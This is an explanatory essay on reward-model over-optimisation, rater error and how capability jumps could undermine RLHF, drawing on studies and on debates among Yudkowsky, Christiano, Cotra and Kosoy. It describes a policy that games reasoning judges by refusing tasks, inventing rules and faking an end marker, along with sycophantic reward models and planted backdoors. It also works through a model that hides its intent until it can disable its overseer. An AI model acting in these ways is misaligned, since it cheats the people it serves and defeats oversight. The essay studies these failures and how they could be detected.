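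The law explained 97–99% of the variation in the researchers' measurements when the gold model's labels had no noise, and about 95% or more when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

Fresh comparisons during training also help. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total drift into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, two rounds would raise the score at a $d$ of 2.7 from 1.36 to about 2.30. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expect the formula to fail if the rounds are very short.

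### Does a larger policy exploit the reward model more?

If exploitation depended on the gap between the policy and the reward model, a larger policy should exploit the same reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, 100 and 500 times the size of the 12-million-parameter reward model.

The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the difference between proxy and gold scores, which measures how far the proxy was exploited, was also nearly the same. The larger policy drifted less over the same number of training steps. Results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters, which is larger than one policy and smaller than the other.

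This counts against the idea that a bigger policy automatically does more damage, since policy size hardly mattered in these experiments while the quality of the reward model mattered a great deal. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and parameter count is a crude measure of skill at producing convincing errors. Gao and colleagues also thought their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that were.

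Other evidence on size is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), an October preprint that reviews how various risks change with scale, cites earlier experiments in which more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. It also cites work on direct alignment methods in which larger models did better.

Direct alignment methods train the policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), scores an answer by how much more likely the policy is to give it than the reference model is. Training raises the score of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

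Removing the reward model does not remove over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the dataset's. This rate rose and then fell as the models drifted from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning described the pattern well. When the researchers allowed a lot of drift, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

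The model with 1 billion parameters began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to it, and with one of the three methods it showed little or no decline. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about policy size, because here the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of making each one larger.

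Rafailov and colleagues also explain how these methods can go wrong without a separate reward model to exploit. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. DPO's objective requires only that A and B end up equally likely. A policy that gives each half the time meets this requirement, but so does one that nearly always gives C. In a small simulated environment, the researchers found that training moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

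### Errors about the rater and errors by the rater

These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its gold standard. With people as raters, their judgement $j$ takes the gold standard's place, and it can differ from the true quality $q$. If $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, the total error is

$$\hat r - q = (\hat r - j) + (j - q)$$

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduce the reward model's error in predicting the rater's judgments, but not the rater's own errors.

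Reducing the first error can make training worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an honest answer deserves 6 points out of 10 and the rater gives it 6. A bluff deserves 2, but the rater misses the fault and gives it 8. A small reward model scores the honest answer correctly but hasn't learned how impressive the bluff looks to the rater, so it gives the bluff 5 and training favours the honest answer. A larger reward model that predicts the rater perfectly gives the bluff 8, so training favours the bluff. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that learning to predict raters perfectly includes learning their errors.

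Gao and colleagues' experiment could not detect rater error, because it treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition. The riddle is an unintended example of such an error. Of 30,000 answers, the one the proxy scored highest described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model gave this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". Most people would call that a mistake by the gold model, but it counted as an improvement in the experiment.

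The researchers name the mismatch between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work, and give the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object as an example. If a perfect reward model had a $\beta$ of zero, the formula would let the gold score rise indefinitely, but with human raters that score would measure their approval, which can differ from what they actually want.

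It is often hard to tell which kind of error causes a fault in a deployed reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five publicly available reward models, including some of the best on a standard leaderboard. In one test, they took questions on which a reward model had scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Ignorance of the correct answer doesn't explain these failures.

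Size seemed to help. Among reward models trained with the same procedure, wrongful agreement fell from 43% with 0.6 billion parameters to 24% with 8 billion. But two other reward models with 8 billion parameters, both built on Llama 3.1, agreed wrongly 31% and 58% of the time. Training data and procedure therefore seem to matter at least as much as a thirteenfold increase in size.

The improvement within the family would make sense if the small model's bias was partly an error about its raters. The remaining bias might also be an error, or it might be an accurate prediction of people who like to hear agreement. Fein and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgements of the same answers, so we can't tell from their figures which it is.

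They did find that some faults are easier to remove than others. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer made the reward models substantially more likely to prefer a wrong one, which would train a policy to express doubt less often. A simple change to the models' internal representations reduced this preference for confident wording. But the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

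Their results on length show that a correction can overshoot. An older reward model favoured long answers. Developers of the newer models tried to remove this preference, but some of those models penalised length so much that they too often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

### A better judge with the same weakness

Some developers now use reasoning models as judges. These models write out an analysis of an answer before scoring it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges resist exploitation better. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using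 these judges' scores as the reward.

The judges that gave a score without reasoning behaved much like Gao and colleagues' proxies. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, but every policy was severely exploiting its judge by the end. A drift penalty didn't prevent this, and neither did giving the largest judge a list of criteria that the gold model had written for each prompt.

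Policies trained against the reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold model, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of them, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. The policies' gold-model scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, which would have counted as a success in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

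One user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The policy refused, wrote that the platform's rules forbade it to write text, and added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended. After the marker, it added a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented rule banning exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples, and the policy did the same kind of thing in all of them. They rewrote the gold model's instructions several times to include warnings about the trick, but the model still gave these answers high scores.

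The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the creative-writing section of the popular Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8%. It inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

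These results illustrate the distinction between the two errors. Policies trained against the simpler judges exploited differences between the judge and the gold model, while those trained against the reasoning judges found a weakness that the judge and the gold model shared. This is probably because the reasoning judges had learned from the gold model's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the policies again exploited only the judge, and their gold scores fell.

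The usual test of a judge, its agreement with the gold model on a fixed set of answers, did not predict what a policy would learn from it, presumably because the set contained few answers like the ones the policy would discover. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9 if it had learned from the gold model's reasoning and 85.1 if it hadn't. The judge with the list of criteria scored higher than either, at 89.7.

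The policy had a small fraction of the gold model's parameters, and nothing suggests that it was more capable overall. Gao and colleagues had expected manipulation of the reward to require more powerful models, but this policy needed only enough trial and error to find one method that reliably worked. There is no evidence that it planned the manipulation.

The result applies less to human raters, who don't share this particular weakness because a person who asked for 350 words and got a refusal would notice at once. It applies more directly to developers who use AI graders to supply rewards and then rely on another AI grader to check the outcome. A policy trained to satisfy a very accurate model of human raters would instead be pushed to find whatever weaknesses people do have.

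### The effort of correcting a larger model

Scale also changes how hard it is to correct a fault. Canale proposes measuring the effort needed to bring each type of fault below a fixed rate as a power of model size:

$$B(N) = aN^{\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size, $a$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the exponent to be measured. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If it is above 1, correcting the fault takes a growing share of a budget that grows in proportion to the model's size.

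In a pilot study on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions. At those rates, correcting a model ten times larger would take about 11% less effort for false answers and three times as much for risky stated dispositions. The estimated exponent for sycophancy was 0.89, which implies nearly eight times the effort, but the data were too uncertain to show whether the true exponent was below 1.

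The pilot used one family of models for most of its results, a low-compute form of training, and questions with only two possible answers. It did not measure reward hacking, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. Canale also shows that if the total effort combines several parts that grow at different rates, measurements on small models will underestimate how quickly the total grows in large ones, because the fastest-growing part comes to dominate.

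In the pilot, Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training on 128 to 256 examples with the trigger was enough to remove the behaviour, but general safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. Developers trying to correct a mistake that all their raters share face a similar difficulty because they don't know which examples to collect, although a planted backdoor isn't a rater's error.

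## What would a sudden jump add to the critique?

A capability jump would leave developers too little time to find the right examples, retrain a model and check the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sharp gains in ability are likely. In an essay on the MIRI website, he gives several reasons why RLHF and similar methods would then fail when they mattered most.

Point 10 is that raters can't penalise an action that kills them, so developers have to train a model while it is too weak to do serious harm and rely on its good behaviour lasting when it becomes much stronger.

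Point 12 gives a reason it might not last. A stronger model has more options in how it reasons and what it can do, so it may have problems that weaker models never showed. Old problems may also come back. For example, a model might stop lying because its raters keep catching it, then start again once it can tell which lies they would miss.

In point 13, Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't appear until models are dangerous. One such problem is a model that behaves well to deceive its developers. He suggests that if we know nothing else about the order in which problems appear, we should guess that this one comes about halfway through. About half the problems would then first appear after models had begun to disguise their behaviour.

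In point 15, Yudkowsky adds that he expects a sharp capability gain to break many safeguards at about the same time, so developers couldn't deal with the failures one by one. His example is human evolution. People still pursued what natural selection favoured just after they invented farming. That changed much later, when contraception and a great deal of other technology arrived far too quickly for natural selection to respond.

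Only point 15 depends on a jump. If models reached a dangerous level over twenty years, developers would still have to train them in safe conditions first and hope that the results carried over. But slow progress would make the last safe model more like the first dangerous one, so what developers learned from the safe model would be more likely to carry over.

### Christiano's replies

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that people have to get safety right on the first try that matters, but he thinks they can learn something from experiments and failures before then. He also thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates how far good behaviour has to carry over, because developers keep training a model as its ability gradually rises, rather than training a weak model once and then making it vastly stronger.

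He considers evolution a weak analogy for this and animal breeding a better one, since developers can deliberately shape what a model learns. He thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans carefully bred each new generation for friendliness, the process might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

On point 13, Christiano argues that developers can study deception in advance. If they don't solve it, the later problems hardly matter, because deception alone is enough for disaster. If they do solve it, they can trust what they observe and study the later problems. This is a good reply if progress is gradual. After a jump, though, developers might face deception and the later problems at once, with no time to solve deception first.

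Christiano thought in 2022 that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about sharp capability gains. He expected AI systems to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it, so he saw no special threshold at which an AI becomes able to improve itself. He also expected AI to be greatly speeding up safety research by the time it could double the pace of AI research.

The same essay says AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority within a few years, and he has since come to expect even faster gains. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether progress will include a sudden jump that gives developers little warning, rather than about whether it will be fast.

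Christiano also writes, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), that almost all the arguments that RLHF as a whole must fail "kick in after human level", and that it isn't clear how far after. If an improved version of RLHF worked for models somewhat more capable than people, those models could help solve the problem for their successors. Flattery and bluffing appear much earlier, and models less capable than their raters have learned both.

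Cotra takes a position between theirs in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In her story, Alex packs decades of innovation into months once Magma releases it. She writes that this is a sharper change than she expects. In the future she considers most likely, abilities improve more slowly, different models specialise in different work, and developers keep training them for years while people use them.

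She doesn't think a more realistic story would change her conclusion unless it also changed one of her three assumptions. But she finds the fast version significantly scarier, because people would have much less time to develop safer training methods or experiment on earlier models.

### Could smooth progress suddenly speed up?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, agrees with Christiano that Yudkowsky is often overconfident. But in a review of Christiano's essay, she criticises his assumption that making AI good at improving itself is like giving it any other ability. Her theoretical work suggests that a powerful ability to improve AI could arrive before most other abilities and immediately become the main source of progress.

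Christiano had earlier suggested that AI progress might follow a hyperbola, which solves the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2$$

where $x$ is ability and $t$ is time. Ability grows faster the higher it gets and heads towards infinity at a definite date, but the curve is smooth all the way. Kosoy suggests that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself. Actual progress follows whichever curve is higher.

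Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability on the ordinary curve is $10/(10-t)$ after $t$ years, and on the self-improvement curve $1/(6-t)$. The self-improvement curve starts far behind and overtakes the ordinary one after about 5.6 years, when both are at 2.25. Ability then starts to grow ten times as fast, though its level doesn't jump. It took more than four years to double to 2.25, and it doubles again in less than three months.

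Someone who had seen only the higher curve could not have predicted this from its shape. The example shows that a break can follow smooth progress, but it gives no reason to think that such a self-improvement curve exists.

A commenter on Kosoy's review reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expected AI to improve gradually until it could do research on its own, and then possibly jump to superintelligence within months, because AI systems think much faster than people.

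Kosoy also doubts that safety research would speed up as much as other AI research. When an AI works on making models more capable, developers can often give it a precise goal, such as a higher test score. They may find it much harder to do this for safety research. Without a precise goal, they would need people to judge the work, and a model could exploit those people as it could any other raters.

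### Sudden changes in behaviour

A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its ability rises smoothly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments, and recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward, which measured what the designers wanted.

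| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell in larger agents | Behaviour changed suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrictions during a COVID outbreak | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin for a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged the car, which slightly slowed the traffic, while larger agents stopped it before it reached the highway. Stopping the car let the highway traffic keep moving quickly, so average speed rose, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car was stuck.

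In the COVID task, the true reward included the political damage from restrictions, but the proxy left it out. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. They kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues counted the political damage as a failure. Some people might call the early restrictions good policy, so this is a less clear example of failure than the stopped car.

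Pan and colleagues varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the traffic task, the larger agents could find and carry out a higher-scoring strategy that the smaller ones had missed, without needing a new kind of intelligence. The proxy and the true reward still tended to rise and fall together in most of the environments, so a designer who checked only for that correlation could easily have missed the danger.

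The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. No detector worked well on every task. One ranked bad agents as more suspicious than good ones 88% of the time in the COVID task, but only 57% of the time in one of the traffic tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

These were small agents with hand-written rewards, and no human raters took part. Pan and colleagues also trained each size separately and tried a limited number of sizes, so a steep but continuous change might look like a sudden one. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that problems always emerge gradually when progress is gradual, since a developer who extrapolated from the smaller traffic agents would have expected a slightly better driver.

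### A model that waits

In his 2022 discussion with Alfour, Christiano described a more dangerous kind of sudden change. An overseer corrects a model whenever it tries to cheat, so the model behaves well. Once the model is capable enough to disable the overseer, it does so, without any earlier failed attempts.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen without a jump. Suppose a model earns 1 point for behaving well, 3 for overpowering its overseer, and −5 for trying and failing. If it would succeed with probability $q$, an attempt earns on average

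$$3q - 5(1-q) = 8q - 5$$

This is more than 1 only if $q$ is above 75%. Suppose $q$ is 10% for the first model and rises by five percentage points with each new one. The first 14 models gain nothing by trying, but the fifteenth does gain, because its attempts succeed 80% of the time.

Harsher penalties can make the warning even weaker. If a failed attempt loses 20 points instead of 5, trying is worthwhile only when $q$ is above 91%, so attempts start later but nearly always succeed. Similarly, if caught bluffs were punished, bluffing became worthwhile only once raters were already missing most bluffs. Cotra makes a related argument that punishing Alex for a failed attempt to seize control would probably teach it to be more patient.

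Real models can't predict exactly when exploiting a rater will work, and some would probably try too early. But a developer can't count on that, especially if training has already penalised clumsy attempts.

Christiano proposed reproducing this pattern in the lab, with an overseer weak enough that a model could overpower it safely. He thought this would persuade the leading AI companies to take the risk seriously. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a lab would be compelling, and he expected a model outside the lab to wait until it thought it could succeed.

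Christiano also worried that developers might end up with methods that work only against models at or below human level. If human raters penalise every attempt to exploit them that they can recognise, a model may learn to avoid only those attempts. Its behaviour would look safe in every test until it became more capable than the raters, when the method would fail.

Laboratory tests with weaker overseers could expose this, but such tests are harder to design for language models. These models have learned from text written by and about people, so a model might behave as if a person were supervising it even when its overseer was much weaker. The experiment would then seem to show that the method worked.

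### What a jump would take away

Developers get the most useful warnings while a model can try something harmful but is still bad at hiding it. A sudden jump could take a model straight past that stage, as in the two-path example. Slow progress doesn't guarantee such warnings either, as the example of the waiting model shows, but it gives developers more models to study and more chances for one of them to misjudge its situation.

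A jump would also leave less time for repairs. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days by restoring an earlier version. A lasting fix takes longer if it needs new preference data, which Lambert expects to arrive in about six weeks. Suppose a developer releases a substantially more capable model every six months. If progress became twice as fast, the next model would arrive after three months, which still leaves time for one round of new data. Progress would have to become more than four times as fast for the next model to arrive before the data.

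That comparison understates the developer's task, which also includes noticing the fault, finding its cause, retraining the model and testing it. A company could delay training a stronger model until the repair is done. Christiano guessed in 2022 that concern about risk would delay AI companies by three to six months if the danger looked significant but rather subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case that ended badly.

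A sudden jump would also prevent developers from using each trusted evaluator to check its successor. Suppose an evaluator can reliably check models up to one level above its own. A trusted evaluator at level 1 can check a model at level 2, which can then check one at level 3, and so on. If models jump from level 1 straight to level 4, there is no trusted evaluator at level 3 to check the new model.

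The developer could use a copy of the level 4 model as the evaluator. The copy would be as capable as the new model, but it may have learned the same habit of exploiting raters, and it could notice a fault without reporting it. Only the level 1 evaluator could check whether the copy's reports were honest, and it can't reliably check a level 4 model.

A jump can therefore defeat assisted evaluation even if there is no capability gap between the new model and its evaluator. The developer knows that the evaluator can find faults but has no good evidence that it will report them. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee honest evaluators either, since a flaw can pass from one to the next, but it lets developers test each one using a trusted evaluator of nearly the same ability.

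After a jump, developers might be able to fill in the missing capability levels by training smaller or less capable versions of the new model. They would have to keep the strongest version out of use in the meantime, so a lot would depend on whether they were willing to wait.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Fast progress could come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found in November 2026 that the company's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

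METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year. But it concluded that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important stages of training without human help.

The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic has committed to extra security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR's range includes values above and below that twofold threshold.

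The public can't check the reasoning in full either. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Impressive progress might attract investors, but crossing its own threshold would oblige Anthropic to take costly precautions, so its interests conflict.

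Other developers report similar trends. *2027*, a personal newsletter and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI has classified its Astra 6.2 model as "High" in self-improvement capabilities. It also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

None of this shows that progress will keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate what that would take. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

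- how strongly research effort improves algorithms, for which they use a value of 1
- how much research effort grows for each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index, which they call largely unknown
- how strongly better algorithms raise the index, for which they use a value of 6.5

Progress can accelerate without more researchers or computing power if the product is greater than 1, which would require each extra index point to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

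Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic engineers' own report that Claude made them four times as productive. Over the 16 index points since early 2025, that is about 9% a point, compounded, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The product is then roughly 0.56, so a 10% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another of about 6%, then one of about 3%, and the extra gains would fade.

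The researchers think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also see evidence that the effect of each point is growing. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. However, research could run short of computing power for experiments, or AI could quickly use up the easy improvements.

Their paper appeared in September, before METR's assessment, and its lead author works at METR. The later result doesn't contradict the paper, because a company can progress twice as fast without reaching the point at which the acceleration sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction in a separate mathematical model, where the feedback can also become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. Seeing no acceleration would therefore not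 be fully reassuring.

The effect on raters also depends on which abilities improve. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to score, and Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. That would mainly affect work where automatic checks can supply the reward. Raters would face a jump only if the gains spread to persuasion, advice, research judgement and other work that people have to assess. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, and warn that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

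The 2026 evidence therefore makes a jump more plausible than it was when Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote their essays, but it doesn't show that one has happened. At METR's central estimate, the developer in the earlier example would get a new model about every 14 weeks, which is still longer than the wait for new preference data. 80,000 Hours points out that faster cycles leave less time to verify each model before it helps build the next.

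### The value of experiments on present models

Yudkowsky expects little from experiments on weak models. He accepts that researchers could try to produce later problems early, but they would have to predict the right problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that would still work on a much stronger model. In a reply to Kosoy, he wrote that he doesn't expect theory to solve the problem either. He thinks humanity should back off from building such systems and first find ways to make people more intelligent.

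Christiano thinks experiments are much more useful, especially on models close to posing a real danger, because such models can show realistic forms of cheating and deception. This is partly why he defends his early work on RLHF. He argues that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI could do for longer and then faced a more abrupt change when they found out.

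He gives ChatGPT as an example of how perceptions can jump. He thinks it had such an impact largely because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. Developers can be surprised in the same way if they stop testing a model for a while, even though its abilities have grown steadily.

Kosoy agrees that experiments can teach researchers something, but doubts they will be enough without a better theory of how trained models behave in new situations. She would stop advancing AI capabilities while researchers work on that theory and experiment on existing algorithms. The stopped-car example supports her caution, since the smaller agents' behaviour gave no hint of what the larger ones would do.

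Researchers can already imitate one part of a jump, the sudden appearance of a large capability gap. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggests training a model with a weak overseer on tasks where a stronger one can check the results. Researchers can create the gap by making the weak overseer much weaker, then measure how much bad behavior the model learns that this overseer misses. They can then test repairs, including penalties, critiques and a series of intermediate evaluators.

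Such an experiment can't reproduce strategies that only a more capable model would find. If progress is gradual, researchers can repeat it with each new model and see which repairs stop working. After a jump, they would have to rely on results from a much weaker model.
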